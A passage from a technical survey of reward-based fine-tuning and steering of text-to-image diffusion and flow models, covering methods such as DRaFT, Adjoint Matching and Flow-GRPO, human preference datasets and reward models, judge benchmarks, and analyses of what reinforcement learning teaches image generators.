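Using the reward's gradient makes training fast. With 45 animal names as prompts and a predictor of aesthetic ratings as the reward, DRaFT learned more than 200 times faster than DDPO. But the gradient can also push the model towards patterns that the reward network scores highly and no person would find attractive. A policy gradient method such as DDPO can exploit such a flaw only if it appears by chance among its samples. DRaFT's objective has no KL penalty, so the optimal model generates only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. In the animal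 experiment, the images improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one another. Training with a different reward, the preference model HPSv2, made images more colourful and less like photographs.

According to Liu and colleagues' survey, the most effective restraint Clark and colleagues tried was to multiply the LoRA correction by a factor below 1 after training, which moves the model partway back to its original weights. Early stopping and a KL penalty worked less well.

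### Adjoint Matching

Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, look for a gradient method that has a defined destination. The destination is the distribution that the KL-penalised objective implies for text models, in which an image's probability is proportional to p_ref(x) · exp( r(x) ). They prove that adding a KL penalty to the denoising paths does not generally lead there. The optimum instead gives a starting noise z and a finished image x the joint probability

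p*(z, x) = p_ref(z, x) · exp( r(x) ) / E[ exp( r ) | z ]

where the average in the denominator covers all images that z can lead to under the reference model. Because of this denominator, every starting noise keeps its original share of the output, however poor its images are.

For example, a deterministic sampler might have two equally likely starting noises, one leading to an image with reward 0 and the other to an image with reward log 3. The desired distribution produces the second image three times as often as the first, 75% versus 25%. Under the formula above, the reward term and the denominator cancel, so both images stay at 50%.

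The solution is to add enough noise during training that the finished image no longer depends on z. The denominator is then the same for every z and drops out. For straight-line flow matching, this "memoryless" schedule is σ_t = √( 2t/(1 − t) ), which is Flow-GRPO's noise formula with a = √2. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that, in the family of schedules they study, only this one trains a network that remains correct with any sampler afterwards, including the usual deterministic one. The proof assumes a perfectly pretrained base model and infinitely small steps.

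The training itself is a regression. For each generated image, the algorithm computes the reward gradient at the end of the path and carries it back, step by step, through the frozen reference model. This gives a vector g_t at every time t, and the trained velocity has to match

v_ref(x_t, t, c) − [ t/(1 − t) ] · g_t

The method does not require backpropagating through the trained network's own chain of steps. A multiplier λ on the reward sets the balance between reward and closeness to the base model.

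Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned a flow-matching model with ImageReward as the reward and gave each method roughly the same running time. They did not use HPSv2 in training. The results below are for deterministic sampling. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its text, and diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt in the feature space of DreamSim, a model of visual similarity.

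| Method | HPSv2 | CLIP score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.9 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 17.3 | 27.8 | 54.1 |
| ReFL | 23.1 | 30.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 (full chain) | 24.1 | 30.1 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 23.3 | 31.4 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 2,500 | 24.1 | 31.6 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 24.5 | 31.7 | 37.2 |

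At nearly the same HPSv2 score, Adjoint Matching with the largest λ kept 66% of the base model's diversity and DRaFT-1 kept 48%. Adjoint Matching's lead over full-chain DRaFT is much smaller, with diversity scores of 39.9 and 36.5 at an HPSv2 score of 24.1 and standard errors of about 1.6 on each. Part of DRaFT-1's loss of diversity may come from truncation. Diffusion-DPO preserved diversity but did not improve either score, so it seems to have changed the model very little in this setting. The target distribution itself requires some loss of diversity because it shifts probability towards high-reward images, and a larger λ increases this shift.

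### Steering without training

A developer can also aim for the reward-weighted distribution at sampling time. In *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the exact term that one must add to the pretrained score at each step:

G_t = ∇_(x_t) log E[ exp( r(x_0, c)/β ) | x_t ]

The average is over all the finished images that could have produced the noisy image x_t when noise was added. For a flow model, adding G_t to the score changes the velocity by −[ t/(1 − t) ] · G_t. Adjoint Matching trains this same correction into the weights, using g_t as a noisy estimate of G_t.

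Computing the average exactly would require generating many finished images from every intermediate stage. The usual shortcut scores only the one-step estimate of the finished image and uses (1/β) · ∇ r( x_t − t · v, c ). This gradient is biased because the reward of an average image is not the same as the average reward. Suppose x_t is equally likely to become either of two images, with rewards of 0 and 2, and β is 1. The logarithm in the exact formula is then log[ (1 + e²)/2 ] = 1.43. The one-step estimate is a blend of the two images, and a reward model that was not trained on such blends might give it almost any score.

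Ouyang and colleagues tested gradient guidance with PickScore as the reward. Weak guidance made no visible difference, and strong guidance produced artifacts, which they attribute to the same adversarial directions that cause problems in gradient training. They propose training a small separate network to predict the average inside the logarithm, and regularising it to improve its gradient. The generator stays frozen, but the method now requires training. They report results comparable to fine-tuned models in one-step generation with at least 60% less compute.

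The simplest method, best-of-n, generates n images and keeps the one with the highest score, so it needs no gradient. If there are no ties, the KL divergence of its output distribution from the base model's is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16. Returns diminish quickly as n grows. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best image is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 2.5 for n = 100.

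Particle resampling selects among images before they are finished. It generates a group of images (particles) in parallel, scores their one-step estimates at intervals, copies the promising ones and discards others. The expected number of copies is proportional to exp( (change in score)/β ). If one of four particles gains β in score and the others gain nothing, the better one gets 1.9 copies on average and each of the others 0.7. The weights multiply along the path, so the early scores cancel and only the final reward counts. With enough particles, the method approaches the desired distribution even if the early estimates are poor. With few particles, poor estimates can permanently eliminate a good image, and the survivors may all descend from one ancestor. The sampler must also add noise, since copies would otherwise stay identical.

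With a deterministic sampler, only the starting noise is left to choose. A search can try random changes to the noise and keep those that raise the score, or it can use the gradient of the reward with respect to the noise. Clark and colleagues describe DOODL, which uses the gradient, and note that it must repeat the optimisation for each prompt and reward. The search must stay within the region of ordinary Gaussian noise, because the generator has not been trained on noise outside it. In a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 numbers, almost all Gaussian noise samples have a length close to 128.

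Judging previews partway through sampling saves compute because weak candidates can be abandoned early. A developer might start 16 images, score the one-step estimates after 10 of 40 steps, and finish only the best four. An early preview can show that a requested object is missing, but not whether the hands will be rendered correctly.

The table gives the compute needed for one delivered image with a 40-step sampler. The numbers are calculated from the step counts, and the search sizes are examples.

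| Method | Forward passes of the generator | Backward passes | Images or previews scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient guidance at every step | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Best of 16 | 640 | 0 | 16 |
| 16 particles, resampled every 10 steps | 640 | 0 | 64 |
| Starting noise improved by gradient, 20 rounds | 800 | 800 | 20 |
| 16 starts, best 4 finished after previews | 280 | 0 | 20 |

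Classifier-free guidance doubles the forward passes in every row. Training uses compute once, while all of these methods use extra compute for each image, so they suit rare or changing requests better than a service with heavy traffic. Selection can only return images that the base model can produce, which limits both the possible gain and the harm from a flawed reward, but gradient guidance and gradient search don't have this limit.

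### Reward Score Matching

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many of the training methods solve one regression problem. The target for the trained score s_θ is the reference score plus the exact guidance term G_t. Since G_t is infeasible to compute, each method uses an estimate Ĝ_t, and the common loss is the average of

C_1 · ( ‖ s_θ − (s_ref + γ Ĝ_t) ‖² + C_2 · ‖ s_θ − s_old ‖² )

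Here s_old is the score of the model that generated the images, and C_1, C_2 and γ are weights that can vary with the timestep. DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO estimate G_t by multiplying the final reward by the noise that the sampler added. ReFL uses the reward gradient at the one-step estimate. DRaFT-K uses the reward gradient at the finished image for the last K steps and sets Ĝ_t to zero for the earlier steps. Adjoint Matching carries the gradient back through the reference model.

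Written this way, the methods have complementary weaknesses. Reward gradients taken at one-step estimates vary little from sample to sample but are badly biased at the noisy early steps. Policy gradients are unbiased but vary widely near the end of sampling. Lee and colleagues find that existing methods often compensate by giving little weight to the steps where their estimates are worst. For reward-gradient methods, these are the early steps, which determine the image's composition. The problem does not show up in an aesthetic reward, but several recent reward-gradient methods did much worse when Lee and colleagues also tested whether images matched complex prompts.

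They used the analysis to redesign four methods. One was TempFlow-GRPO, a successor to Flow-GRPO, which they changed to generate more alternative continuations from the noisy steps. With this change, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.97 on GenEval at about a fifth of the estimated training cost. They took the original method's curve from the published figure instead of rerunning it, so they could not check whether the faster model also strayed further from the base model. In a small two-dimensional test with a known answer, they found that an unbiased estimate can be worse than a biased one when there are few samples.

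The methods are therefore not interchangeable, even though they share a formula. How much a model learns from a fixed budget depends on the quality of the gradient estimate, and the pull towards the reference model can be strong or, as in the original DRaFT, absent. DiffusionNFT is closely related but does not fit the formula exactly. Diffusion-DPO does not fit it at all, because it learns from stored pairs and has no reward from which to estimate a gradient. The framework therefore cannot be used to decide whether a developer with a set of human choices should train on the pairs directly or fit a reward model first. Lee and colleagues also say that their redesigns do not eliminate reward hacking.

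## Human comparisons and the reward models trained on them

Apart from Diffusion-DPO, the methods described so far need a reward. For qualities such as beauty and realism, it usually comes from a model trained on human comparisons. These comparisons measure taste, and the result depends on who judges, which images they see and what instructions they follow.

### Four datasets

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through an annotation company. For each prompt, an annotator saw four to nine images and rated each one on a seven-point scale for match with the prompt, fidelity and overall quality. The annotator also ticked boxes for faults such as distorted bodies, then ranked the images from best to worst. Under the instructions, fidelity and harmlessness usually outweigh agreement with the prompt when the criteria conflict, unless one image matches the text clearly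 better and is only slightly worse otherwise. A ranking of k images yields up to k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the dataset has about 15 comparisons per prompt but far fewer independent judgments than comparisons.

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected choices from people who had written the prompts themselves. Visitors to a web app typed a prompt, saw two images and picked the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. These users knew what they wanted, which a hired annotator can only guess. However, a few prompts recur often. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that prompts with more than 50 repetitions account for 34.9% of the examples. To compensate, Kirstain and colleagues give each example less weight the more often its prompt occurs.

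For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues employed 57 contractors without special training in art. They had ChatGPT rewrite prompts from an online collection in which 15% of prompts named the artist Greg Rutkowski. One contractor ranked each group of four training images, and ten ranked each group in the test set. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) extended the dataset to HPD v3, adding images from newer generators, photographs, and choices by users of the image service Midjourney. Apart from the Midjourney choices, each new pair was judged by 9 to 19 annotators. To qualify, an annotator had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

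| Dataset | Judges | Prompts | Comparisons | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Hired annotators, 95.8% with at least college-level education | 8,878 | 136,892 | 65.3% between two annotators |
| Pick-a-Pic, as used for PickScore | 4,375 app users | 37,523 | 583,747 | 68.0% between users and outside raters, with half credit for some ties |
| HPD v2 | 57 contractors | About 108,000 | 798,090 | 61.6% to 93.1%, depending on the generators |
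| HPD v3 | Trained annotators and Midjourney users | More than 100,000 | 1.17 million | 76.5% on average |

The agreement figures are not directly comparable. Ma and colleagues report an average of 59.9% for HPD v2, which is below the lowest value that Wu and colleagues report for any two generators, so the two teams must have calculated agreement differently. Annotators also agree more often when the images differ more in quality. In HPD v2, they agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the weaker generator GLIDE, but on 65.2% of those between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 1.4.

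### The human ceiling

The ImageReward model predicts annotators' choices with 65.1% accuracy, almost exactly the rate at which two annotators agree, but a model could do better. If annotators judge independently and a share p of them prefers the more popular image in every pair, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.653 when p is about 0.78. A model that always picked the more popular image would then match a single annotator 78% of the time, or somewhat less if p varies from pair to pair. Xu and colleagues also found that the majority vote of their annotators matched a researcher's choice 73.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a single annotator.

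A model can predict people's choices better than an individual can without detecting anything that people miss. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because it predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. But the experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they did not know what the users had in mind. The test set has only 500 examples, so the sampling error is up to about two percentage points.

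### Learning a score from pairs

Reward models for images, like those for text, are usually trained with the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. If the preferred image scores 0.2 points higher, the formula gives it a 55% chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.60. A lead of two points reduces the loss to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The pairs also do not determine how scores compare across prompts, since both images in a pair share a prompt.

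Kirstain and colleagues set the target probability to one half for ties. Liu and colleagues' survey describes the Plackett-Luce model, which handles whole rankings by treating each one as a series of choices. If three images have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance of being ranked first, and the second then has a 73% chance of beating the third, so this ranking has a probability of 49%.

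Ma and colleagues' model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each score. If two images' means are two points apart, the higher-scoring image has an 88% chance of winning when the scores are certain, but about 73% when each has a standard deviation of 2. Larger standard deviations therefore bring the predicted odds closer to even without changing the mean scores. This method raised accuracy on Pick-a-Pic from 70.6% to 72.8%, and by less than one percentage point on three other test sets.

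The networks that compute the score have also changed. PickScore and HPSv2 use CLIP, which turns the prompt and the image into one vector each and compares them. This is fast, but a single vector can easily lose the information about which colour belongs to which object. ImageReward uses BLIP, whose text encoder can attend to parts of the image. HPSv3 uses the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, which processes image and text together.

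Ma and colleagues trained three backbones on the same data. On the HPD v3 test set, CLIP scored 63.5%, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL 66.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL 76.9%. On HPD v2, the smaller Qwen2-VL did slightly worse than CLIP. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from increasing the model's size rather than from switching from CLIP to Qwen2-VL.

Other reward models cover more criteria or more media. MPS, a multi-dimensional score, was trained on 918,000 comparisons and did slightly better than HPSv3 on ImageReward's test set (67.5% versus 66.8%). UnifiedReward scores images, videos and answers to questions about images. *Omni-Reward* describes a dataset of 248,000 preference pairs for a model that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. It also allows preferences stated in free-form text, on the grounds that fixed pairs cannot capture personal tastes.

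### Model judges and learned rubrics

A model judge can evaluate images without new human comparisons. The simplest methods are to ask it which of two images is better or to have it score each image separately. Separate scores suit reinforcement learning, which needs a number for every image, but they are often too coarse.

Methods such as TIFA and DSG make the judgment more specific by using a list of questions. For the prompt "two red apples beside a blue cup", a language model can ask whether there are two apples, whether they are red, whether there is a blue cup and whether the apples are beside it. A VLM answers the questions, and the score is the share of yes answers. The answers show which requirements the image failed, but questions based only on the prompt miss flaws it doesn't mention, such as a distorted hand.

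Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, instead learn a fixed rubric from human choices, in four steps:

1. A VLM looks at 256 pairs with their human labels, explains each choice and turns the explanations into general yes-or-no rules.
2. A judge model applies every rule to every image. The probability it gives to the answer "yes" is the image's score on that rule.
3. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the human choices from the differences in rule scores. A penalty on the size of the weights removes redundant rules, and only rules with positive weights remain.
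4. The VLM studies pairs that the rubric still ranks wrongly and proposes new rules, and the process repeats.

The reward is the weighted sum of the rule scores. If the rule "all requested objects are visible" has a weight of 2 and "bodies have no distortions" a weight of 1, an image with rule scores of 0.9 and 0.4 gets 2.2, and one with 0.5 and 0.9 gets 1.9. A developer can see from the rule scores why the first image won, but couldn't tell from a single learned score. The method depends on more human data than the 256 pairs because a reward model trained on such data helps to select them.

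A different approach is to train a model to give reasons with its scores. For *RationalRewards* (2026), a larger VLM wrote explanations for 80,000 existing human preferences, and about 72% of the explanations passed a check for consistency with the human choice. The rest were unsuitable for training, even though the VLM was given the human choice before writing them.

### Accuracy on current benchmarks

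For image understanding, *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) provides 5,211 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The most accurate models at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the better answer in 72% of cases, and most models did poorly on reasoning and safety.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers newer models and adds generated images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: text-to-image generation, image editing, mixed sequences of text and images, and visual reasoning. For the three generation tasks, nine model judges first compared each candidate pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which at least 90% of these verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then judged each remaining pair. The researchers removed pairs with ties, weak preferences or strong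 disagreement, which left about half.

The table shows accuracy on the text-to-image pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

| Judge or reward model | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among human annotators | 95.3% | Hu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash with learned rubric | 71.4% | Kao and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | Kao and colleagues |
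| GPT-5 | 70.5% | Hu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with learned rubric | 62.5% | Kao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | Hu and colleagues |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8% | Kao and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | 59.4% | Kao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| VQAScore, which questions a VLM about the image | 58.3% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageReward | 54.0% | Hu and colleagues |

Later papers repeat the top figure of 74.4%. *Think Before You Score* (September 2026) reports it for Gemini 3 Pro, along with 73.1% on GenAI-Bench, another set of human choices. *RubricRM* (2026) reports it for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may be a labelling error.

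The gap between 74.4% and 95.3% exaggerates how far model judges fall short of people on ordinary images. The filters raised human agreement by removing pairs that divided the annotators. They also removed pairs on which the model judges nearly all agreed. The judges were probably right about most of those pairs, so removing them probably lowered the models' scores. GPT-5 was one of the nine judges used for filtering and Gemini 3 Pro was not, so the filter may also have put GPT-5 at a slight disadvantage.

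HPSv3 reached 76.9% on its own test set but only 59.4% here, so its score transfers poorly to newer generators and harder prompts. Learned rubrics transfer better, though one of Kao and colleagues' comparisons makes their benefit look larger than it is. When Qwen3-VL-8B scored images separately without a rubric, its accuracy was 26.5%, because it gave both images the same score in about 63% of pairs. With half credit for ties, its accuracy was 58.0%, so the rubric's gain is closer to 4.5 points than to the apparent 36.

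Hu and colleagues found that judges agreed with people up to 12 percentage points less often when both images came from the same model. This result matters more for reinforcement learning than the ranking of judges does, because GRPO's rewards come only from these harder same-model comparisons. Reward models are more reliable for ranking generators, because errors on single images average out. In Ma and colleagues' tests, HPSv3's ranking of generators had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking.

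Judges' accuracy also varies by criterion. In *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), a benchmark for judges of edited images, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.83 on whether an edit followed the instruction, 0.60 on whether the rest of the image stayed consistent and 0.45 on visual quality. In visual reasoning, Hu and colleagues found that judges were strongly biased towards answers with images. Judges were 28 to 49 points more accurate when people preferred the answer with images than when they preferred the text-only one.

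### A preference for the attractive image

In some sets of human comparisons, the preferred image is usually the more attractive one, almost regardless of the prompt. Ma and colleagues tested, as a baseline, an aesthetic predictor that scores images without using the prompt. It matched 76.8% of the human choices in HPD v2, compared with 74.0% for ImageReward and 65.1% for untuned CLIP, which measures how well an image matches the text. On Pick-a-Pic, where users judged images for their own prompts, the same predictor did no better than chance. The difference could come from the judges or from the images, since HPD v2 includes images from weak generators, which both look worse and match their prompts less well. Even so, Kirstain and colleagues observed that PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic, sometimes scored a prettier image higher than one more faithful to the prompt.

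For each subject in HPD v3, Ma and colleagues kept only the 10% of photographs that an aesthetic predictor rated highest, so the top of the dataset's scale reflects a particular kind of beauty. When they used several reward models to select images over repeated rounds of refinement, PickScore led to oversaturated colours. Kao and colleagues report that common reward models give higher scores to images with bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and people in the centre. In one example, they asked a generator trained on HPSv3 for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator added a person, and the image still received a high score.

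Training on these preferences can reduce a model's range. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 lowered its style score on the automatic test UniGenBench++ from 87.6 to 81.2 for short prompts and from 91.7 to 82.7 for long ones. The overall score fell by 2.2 points for short prompts and 1.4 for long ones. The harm was not general, since the same training raised the overall score for short prompts on TIIF, another test of prompt following, from 65.3 to 68.8.

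ImageReward's annotation guidelines put images that are meant to be plain, ugly or disturbing at a disadvantage. They count aesthetic appeal as part of fidelity and class images that cause psychological discomfort as harmful, and both criteria usually outweigh how well an image matches the prompt. An annotator who follows these rules may rank a pleasant picture above a frightening one even when the user asked for horror.

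### What an average vote leaves out

A pairwise comparison records which image an annotator preferred but not why. Xu and colleagues' annotators found body problems in about 21% of images on average across prompt categories, but a comparison does not show whether a malformed hand decided the choice or went unnoticed. Shrinking images before training the reward model can also erase small faults. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues shrank training images to 448 by 448 pixels, so a finger 20 pixels wide in a 1,024 by 1,024 image would be about 9 pixels wide.

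Rare requirements have little effect on benchmark results. If a requirement decides 1% of the pairs, a reward model that performs at chance on those pairs loses only half a percentage point of accuracy, but a user who needs that requirement met can't rely on the model's judgment of it.

The judges also don't represent the general public. Of Wu and colleagues' 57 contractors, 32 were women and 25 were men, but 37 were between 25 and 35 years old and only 7 were older. Kirstain and colleagues recruited their users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. These details don't show how much the scores would change with other judges.

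Preference training would neglect minority tastes even if the annotators were perfectly representative. If 80% of people prefer one style and 20% another, the Bradley-Terry model scores the first style log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, higher. A generator that maximises this score will produce the first style every time. Filtering for agreement makes minority tastes harder to detect. Ma and colleagues trained on annotated pairs with an agreement confidence above 95%, which removes careless labels but also many pairs on which people's tastes differ.

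Pick-a-Pic keeps anonymous user identifiers, so researchers can study individual tastes. In its experiments with real users, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward for each of the 631 people with the most comparisons and tests it on 50 held-out choices per person. Such a method has much less to learn from when a user has made only a few choices.

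## Training experiments on image generators

Some training experiments avoid the uncertainties of human taste by using prompts with requirements that a program can check. If a prompt asks for four giraffes, a program can count the giraffes in the image. But these programs also make mistakes, and training can exploit those mistakes just as it exploits a reward model's.

### GenEval and Flow-GRPO's results

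Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, provide 553 short prompts built from templates. The prompts ask for one object, two different objects, two to four copies of an object, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given position relative to each other, or two objects in different colours. The last task is called attribute binding, because the model has to attach each colour to the right object. A program checks each image in four steps:

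1. An object detector trained on photographs finds the objects and outlines them.
2. For counts, the program compares the number of confident detections with the number in the prompt.
3. For positions, it compares the centres of the two objects, which must be a minimum distance apart.
4. For colours, it cuts out each object, replaces the background with grey and has CLIP choose the colour.

An image counts as correct only if it meets every requirement. The overall score is the average of the six task scores. On 1,200 images, the program's judgments matched those of human annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

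For Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues generated training prompts from the GenEval benchmark's templates and removed any that matched a test prompt. They gave position and counting prompts the largest shares because the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, did badly on them. Training raised the model's overall GenEval score from 63% to 95%. Its score rose from 24% to 99% on position, from 50% to 95% on counting and from 52% to 86% on attribute binding.

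They also trained the model to write a given text on a sign. To compute the reward, they divide the number of character edits needed to correct the text by its length and subtract the result from 1, so "RESTAURANT" with one wrong letter earns 0.9. Accuracy by this measure rose from 59% to 92%.

The gains carried over to some new cases. A model trained on 60 kinds of object improved from 64% to 90% on GenEval-style prompts with 20 other kinds. A model trained to draw two to four copies of an object improved from 13% to 48% on prompts for five or six. On T2I-CompBench++, a test with quite different prompts, the score for positions in the image plane rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while the score for textures fell slightly.

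### Harder tests

GenEval has become less accurate as generators have improved. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgments of images from eight models. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, GenEval's scores were within about three percentage points of the human scores. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GenEval's score was 75.4% and the human score was 93.1%. When a language model rewrote the prompts to be longer, the same generator's human score reached 96.7%, so the test leaves almost no room for improvement. *EPIC* (2026) also shows images that GenEval marked wrong but GPT-5.5 judged correct.

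The drift makes Flow-GRPO's score harder to interpret. If the detector rejects images that people would accept, a model trained on its output can raise its score by drawing objects in the form the detector recognises. This may account for part of the gain from 63% to 95%, although it is unlikely to explain the rise in position accuracy from 24% to 99%.

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts that each combine three to ten elements (objects, attributes, counts or relations), such as four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. Kamath and colleagues had people check each element separately. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, getting 85.3% of elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. The whole-prompt score is lower mostly because one wrong element fails the entire prompt. If each element came out right independently with a probability of 0.853, a ten-element prompt would succeed 20%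 of the time, and the average over all prompt lengths would be 38%. Errors were most common in counting, spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing".

To automate the scoring, Kamath and colleagues use a VLM to estimate the probability that each element is correct, then take the geometric mean of these probabilities. One badly drawn element lowers the mean sharply, which is appropriate because the whole prompt has to be right. Researchers already train models for this test, and *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes 50,000 training prompts for it that are separate from the official 800.

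The human scores for GenEval 2 cover models up to 2025. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests newer models on 801 prompts that are hard to satisfy but possible to check, such as a request for 23 dice that add up to 131. When a question needs precise evidence, a VLM marks the objects in the image and a program computes the answer from the marks. Google's Nano Banana Pro satisfied all requirements in 23.9% of the scored tasks, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 in 14.9%, and the open model FLUX.2 dev in 3.5%. GPT-6 Astra, which drew the pictures by writing code, reached 40.5%, though its pictures were less attractive. The researchers looked for prompts at the limit of current models, so these percentages are a poor guide to performance on everyday requests. The program also drops tasks in which the VLM cannot mark the objects reliably, so different models' scores cover slightly different sets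 of tasks.

### What the model learned

A higher score can mean that the model has acquired a new ability, or that it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, separate the two for Flow-GRPO. They generated 32 images for each GenEval prompt with the base model and with the trained model, using the same starting noises. They then estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k images is correct. If m of n images are correct,

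pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from n. A prompt with 5 correct images out of 32 has a pass@1 of 16% and a pass@8 of 79%.

Zhang and Liu also count extra objects as errors, which GenEval's official rule does not. This lowers the overall scores to 51% before training and 91% after.

| Skill | Base model, pass@1 | Base model, pass@32 | Trained model, pass@1 | Trained model, pass@32 | Base images needed to match one trained image |
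|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 97% | 5 |
| Attribute binding | 37% | 90% | 79% | 98% | 8 |
| Position | 16% | 69% | 94% | 100% | More than 128 |

Within 32 attempts, the base model could already satisfy almost every prompt for single objects, two objects, counting and colours. Training made success more frequent, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening. Outside position prompts, generating 8 images with the base model and choosing the best with the same detector recovers 90% of the gain.

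For position, by contrast, the base model never solved 31 of the 100 prompts in 32 attempts, and the trained model solves those prompts 93% of the time. Zhang and Liu call this unlocking. The prompts are ordinary, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella. When they drew 128 images per prompt from the base model, it solved 20 of the 31 at least once, so it already had the ability to solve those, though it rarely did. The trained model solved the remaining eleven 92% of the time.

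Text rendering shows both effects. Zhang and Liu required the whole text to be correct, and the success rate on 200 prompts rose from 19% to 64% after training. The final rate is much lower than Flow-GRPO's 92% because a single wrong letter now counts as a failure. Of 42 texts that the base model never wrote correctly in 32 attempts, the trained model wrote 37 correctly at least once.

### Why some skills sharpen and others unlock

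Zhang and Liu's explanation starts with a single prompt. GRPO compares the images in a group, so it can reinforce only what some of them already get right. If each image succeeds with probability p, a group of G images contains no success with probability

(1 − p)^G

Flow-GRPO samples images in groups of 24. If each image has a 5% chance of being correct (p = 0.05), about 29% of groups contain no correct image (0.95^24 ≈ 0.29). At p = 0.01, the share is 79%. The reward for a spatial relation is all or nothing, so the model cannot learn from these groups where to put the objects, although partial credit can still teach it to draw both objects. The model also cannot search more widely when every attempt fails, because Flow-GRPO fixes the amount of noise and the network controls only the mean of each step.

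Unlocking a prompt that never succeeds then depends on what the model learns from other prompts. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, and words such as "left of" seem to have little effect on the base model's images for any of them. Training on a position prompt that sometimes succeeds corrects this shared fault, which also helps with prompts that never succeed. At the base model's average success rate of 16%, more than 98% of groups would contain at least one correct image to learn from.

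The results fit this account in two ways. First, when the base model drew both objects on the 31 unsolved prompts, it arranged them as requested only 5% of the time, compared with 98% after training, so the problem was the layout rather than the objects. Second, the final success rate on position prompts hardly depended on how often the base model had solved them. Prompts it had solved 0, 1–2, 3–8 or 9–16 times in 32 ended at 93%, 91%, 97% and 95%. On the other skills, the corresponding rates were 31%, 44%, 82% and 93%, as expected if training mainly amplified existing successes.

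To see which effect comes first, Zhang and Liu trained the same base model on position prompts with 60 kinds of object. After 26,000 images, training had helped only about as much as allowing one extra attempt. After 78,000, the success rate had risen from 17% to 53% for prompts with two familiar objects and from 17% to 40% for prompts with two unfamiliar ones. On prompts that the base model had never solved, the trained model succeeded 45% of the time with familiar objects and 14% with unfamiliar ones, so it had not learned "left of" as a rule that applied equally to all objects. Liu and colleagues trained for longer and reached 84% on position prompts with unseen kinds of object, so the gap seems to shrink with more training.

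The explanation remains tentative. Zhang and Liu did not measure whether the updates from different prompts point in the same direction. Position prompts also made up 41% of the training samples, and position was the skill with the most room for new coverage, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the kind of fault from the effects of these two factors. In their own training, they did one run per setting and used the same detector to supply the reward and judge the results.

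### The dispute over reward hacking

Liu and colleagues report very little reward hacking with a well-tuned KL penalty. The model reached a GenEval score of 95% with or without the penalty, though training took longer with it. They checked for side effects by generating images for DrawBench, a set of varied prompts, and scoring them with four automatic measures of quality. One of these, DeQA, is a VLM trained to rate image quality.

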